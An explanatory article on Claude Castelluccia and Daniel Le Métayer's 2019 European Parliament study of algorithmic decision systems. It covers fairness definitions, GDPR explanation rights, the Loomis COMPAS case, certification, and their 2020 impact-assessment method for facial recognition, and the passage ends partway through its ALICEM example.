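# Claude Castelluccia's proposals for regulating algorithmic decision systems

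## Castelluccia, the 2019 study and the law it started from

Claude Castelluccia is a computer scientist and privacy researcher at Inria, the French national institute for computer science. In March 2019 he and an Inria colleague, Daniel Le Métayer, completed a study for the European Parliament on computer systems that make decisions about people, or help companies and officials make them. Such systems influence who gets a loan, a job, a medical treatment or parole. *Understanding algorithmic decision-making* (Castelluccia and Le Métayer, 2019) describes the benefits and risks of these systems, defines the terms used in debates about them, and examines legal and technical ways to control them.

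Both men worked on privacy before turning to algorithmic decision systems. Castelluccia headed Privatics, Inria's privacy team, from July 2014 to October 2019, according to *PRIVATICS*, the team's entry in the RNSR, the French government's register of research units. The biography attached to his talk *An Introduction to DataVeillance (Data + Surveillance)* lists visiting posts at Stanford and the University of California, Irvine, and research on anonymising data and analysing internet surveillance. Le Métayer belonged to the same team and worked on the interaction between law and technology. The biography in his *Digital, the law and our privacy* also mentions public warnings about two French measures, the Intelligence Act of 2015 and a 2016 decree on TES, the state's database of identity documents.

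The Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA), which gives members scientific advice, commissioned the study. Kritikos (2019), in *Is algorithmic transparency and accountability necessary and/or feasible?*, attributes the request to Eva Kaili, the Greek member who then chaired the panel. Kaili also requested a companion study on how to govern algorithms, which the University of Nottingham carried out. According to the disclaimer at the front of the Inria study, its authors are solely responsible for the content, which does not represent the Parliament's official position.

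The study is a literature review, and Castelluccia and Le Métayer ran no experiments of their own. They used scientific papers for the technical questions, reports by public agencies, ethics committees and campaign groups for the policy questions, and newspapers and websites for how organisations were using the systems. They drew on such varied sources because the field was moving fast and much of the work on explaining algorithms had not yet reached peer-reviewed journals. In their view, the many existing reports rightly warned of social dangers but neglected the technical side. A literature review suits a work whose main contribution is to sort and define, but its facts about any particular system are only as reliable as the sources it cites, some of which are newspaper stories or reports by campaign groups.

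### What counts as an algorithmic decision system

An algorithm is an unambiguous procedure for solving a problem. It takes in data and returns a result. A programmer can write it by hand, or a machine-learning program can derive it from examples. Castelluccia and Le Métayer use "algorithmic decision system" (ADS) to mean an algorithm that makes or supports decisions, together with its parameters, training data and context of use.

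A credit score shows why they include so much. The algorithm takes facts about a loan applicant, such as income and past repayments, and returns a number that estimates the risk of default. But the formula alone leaves out most of what matters to the applicant. The lender sets the score below which it refuses a loan. If machine learning produced the formula, past lending records shaped it, along with any prejudice they contain. In the United States, employers, insurers and landlords increasingly consult credit scores too. A disparity between groups may also show up only in the results, not in the code. The study cites figures from Missouri in which residents of postcodes with large minority populations had markedly worse insurance scores, even after the analysts allowed for income, education and unemployment.

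The definition of ADS also covers every degree of human involvement, from a driverless metro to a diagnostic program whose suggestions a doctor can ignore.

Such a system involves three groups of people. Designers build it, operators or users put it to use, and affected persons are subject to its decisions. In the credit case, these are the scoring company, the bank and the applicant. The groups can overlap, as when a shopper uses a recommendation system that also steers the shopper's own choices. The loan applicant is in a weaker position than the shopper because the bank imposes the system and the applicant may not know it exists.

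### Showing, explaining and justifying

Any software should be safe, secure and respectful of privacy. Because algorithmic decision systems can seriously affect individuals, Castelluccia and Le Métayer add further requirements, which they divide into intrinsic and extrinsic ones.

Intrinsic requirements concern the algorithm itself, as a mathematical function from inputs to outputs, in the setting where it operates. Fairness is the main example. The study defines it as the absence of undesirable bias, and treats discrimination as a form of unfairness tied to particular kinds of data, such as ethnic origin, gender or political opinions. Once fairness has been defined, an engineer can test a system against the definition or build one to satisfy it. Choosing the definition is a political decision, which the study illustrates with COMPAS, a commercial tool that some American courts use to estimate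 whether a defendant will reoffend. The newsroom ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk far more often than white ones. Its developer relied on a different measure, under which a high score should mean the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that a tool cannot in general satisfy both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates.

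An invented example shows the conflict. In two groups of 100 people, 50 reoffend in the first and 20 in the second. A tool flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. In the first group it flags 50 people, 20 of them wrongly, which is 40% of the 50 who never reoffend. In the second it flags 20 people, 8 of them wrongly, which is 10% of the 80 who never reoffend. Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, yet someone who never reoffends is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second. Engineering skill cannot settle which of these two measures a court should care about.

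Extrinsic requirements concern what people can find out about the link between a system's inputs and its outputs. The study's general term for this is understandability, which has two main forms.

Transparency means that the system's code, design documents and parameters are available, along with the training data if the system learned from data. They do not have to be published. For example, a bank that opens its scoring model to one auditor, who must keep it confidential, is transparent to that auditor.

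Explainability is the availability of explanations, which requires somebody to supply information beyond the system itself. An explanation can describe how the system operates, the logical relation between inputs and results, or the causes of a result. It can be global, covering the whole algorithm, or local, covering one outcome: "we refused you because of two missed payments last year". It can take the form of a decision tree, a chart, highlighted text or a counterexample. The best kind depends on who receives it and why. For example, an applicant who wants to challenge a refusal needs a different explanation from an inspector who checks for discrimination.

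The 2019 study follows the computer scientist Reuben Binns in defining accountability as the duty to justify one's conduct to someone else, with the risk of a sanction if the justification is inadequate. This duty falls on people and organisations, and it applies to both intrinsic and extrinsic requirements. A lender might have to provide evidence that its model does not discriminate, the source code, or an explanation of why it refused a particular loan.

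Other writers often use "transparency" for anything that makes a system less opaque. The narrower usage makes it clearer that a bank could disclose all its code and still leave an applicant with no idea why it refused them. Castelluccia and Le Métayer summarize the three ideas as showing, explaining and justifying.

### What the GDPR already required

When the study appeared, the main EU law on the subject was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which had applied for less than a year. It regulates the processing of personal data and puts most duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. In the credit case, the controller is normally the bank. The GDPR has no general set of rules for ADS, but several of its provisions affect them.

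| Provision | What it provides | Which decisions or processing |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | The controller must tell people about automated decision-making when it collects their data, or within a month if the data come from elsewhere. It must give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the expected consequences. | At least the solely automated decisions under Article 22 |
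| Article 15 | People can obtain the same information on request. | The same |
| Article 22 | People have a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions, with exceptions. | Decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects |
| Recital 71 | Safeguards should include a right to an explanation of the decision reached. | The same, but a recital does not bind |
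| Article 35 | The controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it starts. | Processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms |
| Article 42 | Public authorities must encourage certification, which stays voluntary. | Any processing under the GDPR |

Article 22 has wide exceptions. A controller may rely on a fully automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A lender will naturally rely on the contract exception. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the controller must still provide at least three safeguards: a human who can intervene, a chance for the person to give their view, and a way to contest the decision.

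Article 35 applies more widely than Article 22 because it omits the word "solely". It requires a DPIA for systematic and extensive evaluations of people "based on automated processing" that lead to significant decisions. A bank whose staff approve every loan can therefore fall outside Article 22 and still have to carry out an assessment. The bank must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people's rights, and set out its countermeasures. If a high risk would remain, it must consult the data protection authority first. But Article 35 does not oblige the bank to show the applicant the result. Certification is an even lighter instrument. A certificate lasts at most three years and does not reduce the controller's own responsibility. Castelluccia and Le Métayer used both the DPIA and certification as models for their later policy options.

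### The dispute over a right to explanation

In 2017, before the GDPR began to apply, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that it does not give people a right to have a particular decision explained. As Castelluccia and Le Métayer report the argument, the word "explanation" appears only once in the regulation, in Recital 71, and recitals only guide the reading of the articles. Article 22(3), the binding list of safeguards, repeats much of the recital's list but omits the explanation. Articles 13 and 14 do not create the right either, they argued, because the controller must provide the information those articles require before there is any decision to explain. Wachter and her co-authors acknowledged that courts might one day read such a right into the text.

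Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that the phrase "right to explanation" matters less than what the binding articles require. They argued that if "meaningful" means anything, meaningful information about the logic of a decision must be some kind of explanation, and they thought even Wachter's side accepted this.

The two camps were therefore closer than their titles suggest. Their real disagreement is about what the study calls local explanations. A bank could satisfy Articles 13 and 14, as Wachter and her co-authors read them, with a general account of its scoring method, and "explanation of some type" might mean no more than that. Two points in the text favour the more generous reading. First, Article 15 repeats the phrase about meaningful information in a right of access that people can use at any time, including after a refusal. This weakens the argument from timing, although the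 word "envisaged", which the article uses of consequences, still suggests that the decision lies ahead. Second, as Castelluccia and Le Métayer themselves argue, the right to contest a decision would mean little to somebody who cannot learn the reasons for it. For example, an applicant who knows only how scoring works in general cannot tell whether the bank has the wrong income on file.

They cautiously accept that the right exists, but doubt it will do much, because it depends on Article 22 and therefore on the word "solely". Wachter and her co-authors had already pointed out that even nominal human involvement could take a decision outside the rule. A loan officer who clicks "confirm" on each refusal might be enough. The study notes that German courts had tested the same wording in the GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive, with results that supported this worry. Wachter and her co-authors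 also read the German Federal Court's judgments on credit scoring as entitling people to know which factors a score used, but not how much each factor weighed.

Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé were more hopeful, arguing that a decision can still be "solely" automated when the human role is nominal. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, took a similar view in guidelines of October 2017. It wrote that human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome, and should consider all the available data. The Working Party also read "similarly significant" effects broadly, and its credit examples ranged from a two-hour bicycle hire to a first mortgage.

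This reading closes the loophole in principle but leaves a problem of proof, because a rejected applicant cannot see whether the loan officer weighed the file or merely clicked through. Castelluccia and Le Métayer concluded provisionally, following Selbst and Powles, that legislators, authorities and courts would have to settle how far the right applies. The EU's Court of Justice has since ruled on the scope of Article 22 and on what controllers must explain.

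### The French alternative

France had already taken a different approach. Its Law for a Digital Republic of October 2016 covers administrative decisions based on algorithmic processing, even when the processing is not the sole basis. The law still applies when an official considers a score before deciding, so an administration cannot avoid it by giving a person a nominal role.

The duties are also more concrete than those in the GDPR. According to Castelluccia and Le Métayer, the administration must tell people that it used an algorithm and, on request, give them the algorithm's rules and the main features of how it applied them. The implementing decree requires this information to be intelligible and to include the criteria and their weights in the person's own case. In the study's terms, this is both a global and a local explanation, and it includes the weights, which German credit scorers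 could keep secret.

The law has two large limits. Administrations don't have to disclose secrets that other laws protect, which could matter when they buy a system from a private company. The duties also apply only to public administrations. Online platforms that rank or list goods, services or content have lighter obligations. They must disclose the main criteria behind a ranking and mark results influenced by a commercial relationship or payment. A private bank that refuses a loan is in neither group, so its applicant can rely only on the GDPR, where the meaning of "solely" is disputed.

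## The March 2019 proposals: accountability, certification and oversight bodies

Castelluccia and Le Métayer end their study with five groups of policy options, which they present as complementary:

1. Governments should support research across disciplines, train engineers, teach the public how algorithmic decision systems work, and give researchers confidential access to data.
2. Experts, officials, professionals, campaign groups and the general public should debate the benefits and risks, including whether a given use is legitimate at all.
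3. Legislators should adapt the law where existing rules prove inadequate, and keep the bodies that advise apart from those that enforce.
4. Researchers should develop tools that help designers build fair and explainable systems, help outsiders test them, and help users question their results.
5. Operators should assess a system's impact before they deploy it, unless it clearly has no significant effect on people's lives, and authorities should encourage certification or, in some sectors, require it.

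These options are mostly about procedure. They don't settle, for example, whether a bank may refuse a loan because the applicant's friends have poor credit. Castelluccia and Le Métayer thought that positions on such matters should come from public debate rather than expert groups. They did not keep to this entirely, since they also held that explainability should be an absolute requirement for systems used by doctors or judges.

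### Why technical remedies are not enough

The study's longest chapter covers technical remedies and presents them as necessary, because a ban on discrimination is hard to enforce if nobody can test a system for it. But the remedies available in 2019 were immature, and the obvious ones often failed. Deleting ethnic origin from the training data does not stop a model from discriminating, because in some cities a postcode predicts ethnic origin well. Engineers can instead adjust the data, the learning procedure or the finished model, but this usually reduces accuracy. Many of these methods could handle only one sensitive attribute with two possible values.

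Better methods would not settle the choice between definitions of fairness that the COMPAS dispute exposed. Suppose a bank has two groups of loan applicants, with 100 people in each, and 50 people in the first group would repay and 20 in the second. Policy A approves exactly the people who would repay. Policy B approves 35 people in each group, starting with those who would repay.

| Policy and group | Approved | Would repay but refused | Would not repay but approved |
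|---|---|---|---|
| A, first group | 50 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| A, second group | 20 of 100 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 |
| B, first group | 35 of 100 | 15 of 50 (30%) | 0 of 50 |
| B, second group | 35 of 100 | 0 of 20 | 15 of 80 (19%) |

Policy A makes no mistakes, so it satisfies "equalised odds", the requirement that error rates match across groups, but it fails "statistical parity", the requirement that approval rates match. The second group's approval rate is 40% of the first group's, below the 80% that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission uses as a rule of thumb. Policy B achieves parity, but it refuses 15 creditworthy people in the first group and lends to 15 people in the second who will default.

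More accurate prediction cannot remove this conflict, because policy A already assumes perfect prediction. Someone who prefers A can point out that a loan the borrower cannot repay does not help the borrower, while someone who prefers B can answer that past discrimination may explain why fewer people in the second group would repay.

### What different people need explained

When a loan officer follows a bank model's recommendation to refuse a loan, different people need very different explanations of the decision.

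The developer needs to know whether the model's result has a sound basis. LIME, a program by Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues, can help. It creates many slightly altered versions of the applicant's file, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula to those outputs, giving most weight to the versions closest to the original. The result might be a bar chart showing that missed payments count heavily against the applicant and a steady income counts in favour. If the postcode has the longest bar, the developer needs to fix the model.

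To tell when to overrule the model, the loan officer needs to know its general criteria and their weights, as well as the reasons for this particular result. The applicant is more likely to want to know why the loan was refused and what would have changed the decision, such as a smaller loan or six months without a missed payment. Researchers call the latter a counterfactual explanation.

One document is unlikely to serve all three. A complete account of a complex model would be as hard to follow as the model itself, while a short one can mislead. Castelluccia and Le Métayer cite work by Athanasios Andreou and colleagues on the explanations Facebook gave users for the advertisements they saw. Facebook showed only the most common attribute, which was often not the one that would have interested the user. Explanations can also help people manipulate the model. If the model uses the number of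 lease contracts as a rough sign of financial trouble, an applicant who learns this can merge two contracts and improve the score without becoming more likely to repay.

Some systems' decisions do not need to be explained to the public. For example, people don't demand an explanation of how a driverless metro makes decisions, because independent experts have validated and certified it.

### Why accountability comes first

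Castelluccia and Le Métayer rank accountability above transparency and explainability as a protection for individuals. Transparency offers limited protection because even experts often struggle to predict a program's behavior from its source code. Explanations are easier to use, but a right to an explanation puts the burden on the affected person.

For this last point they rely on Edwards and Veale's *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018). Few people have ever used the existing right to see the data an organisation holds about them, and those who use it effectively are mostly journalists and insiders. An explanation also arrives after the harm and may not reveal the problem. A rejected applicant may correctly learn that missed payments caused the refusal, but only somebody with access to all the files can find out whether the bank treats similar applicants from another ethnic group more leniently.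 Edwards and Veale warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right that is hard to use creates the impression that the problem has been solved. They compare it with consent to online privacy policies, which hardly anyone reads.

Accountability shifts the burden of proof to the system's operator. A bank, for example, must show through impact assessments, audits and certification that its system meets the requirements, and it faces a penalty if it cannot. The companion study, *A governance framework for algorithmic accountability and transparency* (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2019), likewise treats transparency mainly as a means to accountability.

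The argument is persuasive for faults that affect whole groups but weaker for individual mistakes. An audit of a million decisions could find the model sound and still miss that a clerk mistyped one applicant's income, an error that a good explanation might expose at once. Castelluccia and Le Métayer accordingly want explanations in most cases as well. Accountability and explanation also conflict less than the ranking implies, since an explanation can be part of the justification that accountability requires.

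Accountability depends on someone competent to check the operator's justification. Edwards and Veale observed that Europe's data protection authorities often lacked the staff and expertise to represent people effectively. Castelluccia and Le Métayer argue that oversight agencies need money, expertise and the legal power to examine source code and training data, without which they could not tell a good justification from a bad one.

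They found a model that combines both approaches in the work of the American law professors Danielle Keats Citron and Frank Pasquale. In a 2014 article on credit scoring, Citron and Pasquale proposed that federal regulators have full access to scoring systems and test them regularly for bias. A separate audit trail would protect individuals by recording the correlations and inferences behind their scores. If intellectual property prevented a company from releasing the trail, a neutral expert could examine it instead. They also suggested letting people change the details in their file to see how their score changes.

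### Trade secrets and outside testing

Castelluccia and Le Métayer propose that transparency and explainability be the default and that an operator who wants an exception must justify it. They accept two main grounds for an exception. The operator may need to protect industrial secrets and intellectual property, or publication may defeat the system's purpose, as when a tax authority reveals how it picks returns to audit. Either ground can justify telling the general public less, but the operator must still submit to independent review. Examiners would see the code and data under a confidentiality agreement. This addresses much of the common objection from companies that disclosure would give away their trade secrets, because their main fear is that competitors will learn them.

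Some operators will refuse to cooperate, and outsiders can then learn about a system only by testing it. AdFisher, a program by Amit Datta and colleagues, simulated new visitors to websites and recorded the advertisements they received, which required no access to anyone's code. Simulated men saw advertisements for highly paid jobs more often than simulated women with the same profile.

The legality of such reverse engineering was uncertain. The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets allows people to discover a secret by observing, studying or testing a publicly available product. But it also protects contractual limits on the use of a secret, so a company can forbid testing in its terms of use. Castelluccia and Le Métayer want the law to state that reverse engineering is lawful when done to analyse or explain a system or to detect bias, whatever intellectual property rights apply.

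Their own chapter on security shows why companies might resist. Florian Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated that outsiders can copy some models by querying them. If a simple scoring model has ten inputs and returns precise confidence values, eleven random queries will usually reveal all its parameters. A researcher looking for bias and a competitor stealing the model may therefore send much the same queries. A rule based on purpose favours the researcher, but the company may find it hard to tell them apart.

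Researchers also need data, and private companies hold much of it. Castelluccia and Le Métayer argue that datasets this large are a matter of public interest, and that researchers should have a right to use them under strict confidentiality. They cite a more radical suggestion from Hetan Shah that companies keep the data they gather for a limited period, perhaps five years. The data would then pass to a national charitable body, which would give certified researchers access.

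### Loomis v. Wisconsin

The study's main example of harmful secrecy is a criminal case involving COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending. Wisconsin prosecutors alleged that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement in it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. A report for the sentencing judge included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk on all three of the tool's scales. It also warned that risk scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone. The judge nevertheless cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision, when he ruled out probation. The two sentences totaled eleven years, six of them in confinement.

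Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, which includes a right to be sentenced on accurate information. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret and did not disclose how it weighed the factors. In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016), in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, wrote that he had seen the same COMPAS report as the judge, had been able to check its 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, and could have used other evidence to dispute the scores. The trial judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores.

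The ruling limited how courts may use COMPAS. A score may not determine the severity of a sentence or whether the offender goes to prison, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether the community can safely supervise the person. Any report that contains a score must also warn the judge of four things:

- The developer has kept the weights secret.
- Nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.
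- Some studies have asked whether it rates minority offenders as high-risk disproportionately often.
- Its users must keep checking and adjusting it as populations change.

These safeguards do not solve the problem that Loomis raised. He could confirm that the form correctly listed twelve previous arrests, but he could not find out how much they counted towards his score. An expert witness for the defence testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The warnings may make a judge more cautious, but they don't let anyone check whether the score is any good.

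The research the court reviewed was inconclusive. A 2007 study for California's prison department found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among its inmates. A 2010 study for the same department found the tool reliable, although its violence scale fell short of the usual standard. Bradley wrote that the court was in no position to evaluate the reliability of such research, which is a good argument for a specialist body that can.

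Castelluccia and Le Métayer consider it unacceptable for trade secrecy to block an audit of a system used in sentencing. They cite the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, who argued that trade secrets should have no special privilege in criminal cases. Companies already share secrets with business partners and regulators under a duty of confidentiality, and Wexler proposed that courts similarly use protective orders to restrict what recipients may do with the information.

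The study wrongly states that the US Supreme Court confirmed the Wisconsin decision. According to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, Loomis's petition asked the Court whether due process allows a judge to rely on a secret risk assessment, and on one that takes gender and race into account. The Court's docket (US Supreme Court, 2016) shows that it asked the federal government for its views, received them in May 2017, and denied the petition on 26 June. By declining to hear the case, the Court left the Wisconsin ruling in force without endorsing it. As the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS denies Loomis petition* (2017) put it, the constitutional question would have to wait for another case. The study's mistake makes the use of secret scores in sentencing look like settled law throughout the United States, when the ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts.

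### Certification and the bodies behind it

Castelluccia and Le Métayer want to separate ethics committees from operational bodies. Ethics committees would organise debate and publish recommendations, and they could cover every sector, since questions about fairness or manipulation arise in all of them. Operational bodies would deal with particular systems. Accreditation bodies would decide who is competent to certify, certification agencies would test systems against stated requirements, and oversight agencies would inspect systems in use and penalise operators who break the rules.

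The operational bodies would be sectoral, because medicine, banking and criminal justice have different risks, practices and regulations. Medicine already has a tradition of certifying devices, and software that supports diagnosis could fit into it. Certification could be voluntary in many fields, as it is under the GDPR, and mandatory in areas such as justice and healthcare. It would be useful only if independent third parties, ideally accredited by a national body, carried out serious audits at a price operators can afford. Some systems change after approval as they learn from new data, so oversight agencies should be able to audit them regularly. Under this scheme, a certifier could have examined COMPAS's weights in confidence and tested the tool on Wisconsin offenders before judges saw its scores.

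The weak point of the proposals is the choice of standards. A certifier checking a lending model for fairness must know whether to look for equal approval rates or equal error rates. Castelluccia and Le Métayer regard that choice as political, yet they expect sectoral authorities to define the certification criteria, and the ethics committees they propose can only make recommendations. Unless a legislature decides, the choice may fall to technical officials.

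They are also wary of new legislation. They think it should wait until legislators understand the problem properly, the public debate has taken place, and existing laws have proved insufficient. Technology was changing quickly, and a hasty law could create more problems than it solved. This caution is in some tension with their other proposals, since compulsory assessments, compulsory certification and new powers to impose penalties would generally need legislation. They also say that existing laws did not address all the issues they identified. Their position makes most sense as a preference for acting sector by sector. They name several candidates for early action, including liability for driverless cars and transparency rules for systems used by judges and doctors.

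### One agency or several

Castelluccia and Le Métayer discuss a different design proposed by the American legal scholar Andrew Tutt. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), he called for a single agency, modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, to supervise how algorithms are developed, deployed and used. Tutt compared black-box algorithms to complex drugs and expected dangerous algorithms to cause crises like those the FDA has faced. He acknowledged that the FDA had met steep resistance at every stage, but thought its record of preventing and containing health crises had made it a fixture of American government. He answered the objection that regulation might stifle a young technology by arguing that the technology's rapid growth and serious risks were the reason to have a regulator.

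In the companion study, the European Parliamentary Research Service found arguments both for regulating algorithms as a single category and for treating them as components of other technologies, and did not choose between the two designs. It concluded that agencies would at least need to coordinate closely so that one could reuse what another had learned about a similar algorithm. It considered powers for a regulator ranging from low-cost incentives to compulsory testing before a product reaches the market. It also found that market pressure was mostly ineffective, and that companies tended to regulate themselves only after whistleblowers or journalists had exposed them. This supports Castelluccia and Le Métayer's insistence on penalties, whichever design a government adopts.

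The sectoral design is stronger for systems with one clear use. A medical regulator already knows the harm a missed tumour can do and how doctors work, which a general algorithm agency would have to learn. The design is less convincing for systems that cross sectors, since a banking regulator, for example, may have no authority over a landlord who consults credit scores. Sectoral agencies would also compete for the same scarce specialists, a problem Castelluccia and Le Métayer partly anticipate by proposing a pool of experts shared by all the agencies. The pool would spread technical knowledge, but it would not determine which agency must act when a bank, an insurer and a landlord all rely on the same faulty score.

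## Impact assessment: the 2019 outline and the 2020 method

Castelluccia and Le Métayer want operators to study a system's benefits and risks before deploying it, which they call an algorithmic impact assessment (AIA). A system that clearly has no significant effect on people's lives, such as an electronic chess game, would not need one, but in doubtful cases the operator would have to do the assessment. They leave the detailed method to the ethics committees or oversight agencies they propose, and offer an outline with three headings: legitimacy, qualities, and integration in the human environment.

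### The 2019 outline

The assessor considers legitimacy first, because an accurate and unbiased system can still do something that nobody should do. The assessor starts with the purpose, such as whether a school authority should rank teachers by algorithm and use the ranking to decide whose contract to renew. The technique may also be objectionable. Machine learning finds correlations, which do not show what causes crime, so Chelsea Barabas and colleagues, whom the study cites, would use it to find factors for causal research and not to predict who will offend. The assessor should examine the criteria as well, for example when an insurer wants to use genetic data.

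Under "qualities", the assessor examines properties such as fairness, accuracy, privacy, security and reliability. When two of these conflict, or when one has several incompatible definitions, somebody must justify the choice between them. A bank, for example, would have to defend its definition of fairness.

The assessor evaluates the system's integration in the human environment by asking whether users understand the results, whether affected people can challenge a decision, and whether outside experts and oversight agencies can examine the system.

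An assessment should also count the risks of not using a system. On criminal justice, for example, Castelluccia and Le Métayer cite Sonja Starr on the danger that risk scores discriminate, but also Jon Kleinberg and colleagues on how predictions might improve judges' decisions. An assessor who looked only at the algorithm's faults would implicitly treat the judges as faultless. But comparing a system only with the status quo can also mislead, because if the status quo is bad enough, almost any system will look good. The 2020 method addresses this by also requiring comparisons with other alternatives.

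### AI Now's proposal and the weakness of the DPIA

Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) had already proposed an AIA for American public agencies in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, a report for the AI Now Institute. Before acquiring a system, an agency would disclose the system's purpose and reach, assess its likely effects on different communities, and plan how outside researchers could study it. The public would then comment. Anyone who thought the agency had hidden a system or assessed it badly could complain to an oversight body or go to court. The agency would repeat the assessment regularly, perhaps every two years.

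AI Now's proposal was meant to prevent cases like one in New Orleans, where the data company Palantir gave its analytics platform to the city's police free of charge. The gift was less visible to the city council than a purchase would have been. After journalists revealed the arrangement, the mayor's office let the contract expire. The proposal would have required the police to disclose the system before using it, however they had obtained it.

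The GDPR's data protection impact assessment (DPIA) served a similar purpose but differed in several ways:

| | DPIA | AI Now's AIA | Castelluccia and Le Métayer's AIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must do it | Public and private organisations | Public agencies | Public and private operators |
| What it covers | High-risk processing of personal data | Automated decision systems, as each agency publicly defines them | Any algorithmic decision system that may significantly affect people |
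| Publication | Not required | Required | Recommended |
| Outside review | The data protection authority, if a high risk would remain | Independent researchers, with continuing access | Recommended, with confidentiality where needed |

Castelluccia and Le Métayer adopted most of AI Now's recommendations and extended them to sensitive systems in the private sector. They agreed with Reisman and colleagues that the lack of publicity and external review was a major weakness of the DPIA. The duty to consult the authority only partly makes up for this weakness, because the organisation first judges how much risk would remain. If the assessment is not published, a rejected loan applicant or a campaign group cannot point out a risk that the bank overlooked.

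The focus on personal data leaves another gap. As Reisman and colleagues pointed out, some predictive policing tools forecast crime by location rather than profiling individuals, but can still lead to heavier policing of some communities than others. Publicity would not be enough either. Reisman and colleagues warned that without oversight, agencies could complete an AIA as a formality and then forget about it.

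### Four tests for facial recognition

In 2020 Castelluccia and Le Métayer developed a fuller method for one technology in an Inria report, *Impact Analysis of Facial Recognition*. Their *Position Paper* (2020) gave a shorter version.

Facial recognition software turns an image of a face into a mathematical template and compares it with others. It can confirm that someone is who they claim to be, as when a phone unlocks (authentication), search a database for an unknown person's identity (identification), or follow one face through several recordings (tracking). The technology is unusually sensitive because people can't easily change their faces, cameras can capture faces from a distance without people's knowledge, and governments and companies already hold huge collections of photographs.

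The two authors thought the public debate mixed up objections to the technology in general, to particular uses and to faulty products. Their method separates these objections into four successive tests:

1. **Purpose.** Is the aim legitimate and important, whatever the method of achieving it?
2. **Means.** Would the proposed strategy achieve the aim, whatever technology carries it out?
3. **Use of the technology.** Would facial recognition be a proportionate way to carry out the strategy if it worked perfectly?
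4. **Implementation.** Is this particular system accurate, secure, fair and accountable enough in the place where it will operate?

A project that fails a test must change or stop. One that passes all four still needs a DPIA, which deals with legal questions such as the basis for processing the data.

The third test assumes that the technology works perfectly, which separates objections that better engineering could remove from those it could not. For example, the CNIL, France's data protection authority, objected to facial recognition at the entrances of two high schools because a badge could control access with much less intrusion, and more accurate cameras would not have changed that.

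The assessor compares the proposal with alternatives, including the present situation, at every test. Each argument is also labelled as established, testable but lacking sufficient evidence, or political. The finding that algorithms can be biased is established, claims about how much facial recognition helps the police are testable but lack sufficient evidence, and the view that regulation should not hold back innovation is political. The labels stop people from presenting what they hope is true as a finding, but participants may disagree about them. For example, a prediction that the police will later extend a system to new uses is partly a political judgement about trust, but past extensions are evidence for it.

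### The train platform

Castelluccia and Le Métayer illustrate the method with an invented project to prevent terrorist attacks on trains. A gate photographs each traveller and opens only if the face matches a reservation and does not appear in a police database.

The purpose is easy to accept, but the strategy is weak because an attacker may hold a valid ticket and be unknown to the police, or may work for the railway. Unless the designers revise the strategy, the project should end here, before anyone debates the quality of the cameras. One alternative is to X-ray luggage and send passengers through security gates, as airports do. This might stop an unknown attacker and would let people travel anonymously, but it would make queues longer. A real assessment would need studies to support each of these claims. The original strategy might be adequate for a different purpose, such as restricting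 a room to a few authorised employees.

If the project continues anyway, either facial recognition or staff could carry out the check. Staff would compare travellers with their reservation photographs, which would be slower and probably cost more. The assessor must also ask whether using the gates to protect trains would lead to installing them in the metro, cinemas and shopping centres, until nobody could move around a city anonymously. Castelluccia and Le Métayer take such slippery-slope arguments seriously, but want people to examine them case by case. They cite France's national DNA database, which the state created in 1998 for people convicted of extremely serious crimes. After successive extensions, it held nearly three million profiles by 2018.

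Error rates matter in the test of implementation. Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that 100,000 travellers pass through the gates and 10 of them are in the police database. The system wrongly flags 0.1% of the travellers who are not in the database and detects 80% of those who are. Raising the confidence threshold, the degree of similarity at which the system issues an alert, might reduce these rates to 0.01% and 60%.

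| Threshold | False alerts | Correct alerts | Wanted people missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | about 100 | 8 | 2 |
| Stricter | about 10 | 6 | 4 |

At the original threshold, about 7% of alerts are correct, even though the system wrongly flags only one innocent traveller in a thousand. The stricter threshold wrongly flags about 90 fewer innocent people but misses two more wanted people. Whether that is an improvement depends partly on what follows an alert, since a quick identity card check does much less harm than an armed arrest.

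The average can also hide unequal treatment. If the false-alarm rate were 0.55% for 10,000 of the travellers and 0.05% for the rest, there would still be about 100 false alerts, but 55 of them would involve the smaller group. The reservation check has errors too. If the gates failed to recognise 1% of ticket holders, they would shut out about 1,000 people. A thorough assessment would measure both checks at the station, because lighting and camera angles affect the results.

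### ALICEM and the 84% figure

The method's main real-world example is ALICEM, a mobile app that the French interior ministry and the national agency for secure documents (ANTS) developed to let people prove their identity online. To open an account, a user presented a passport and recorded a video of their face. A server compared the video with the passport photograph.

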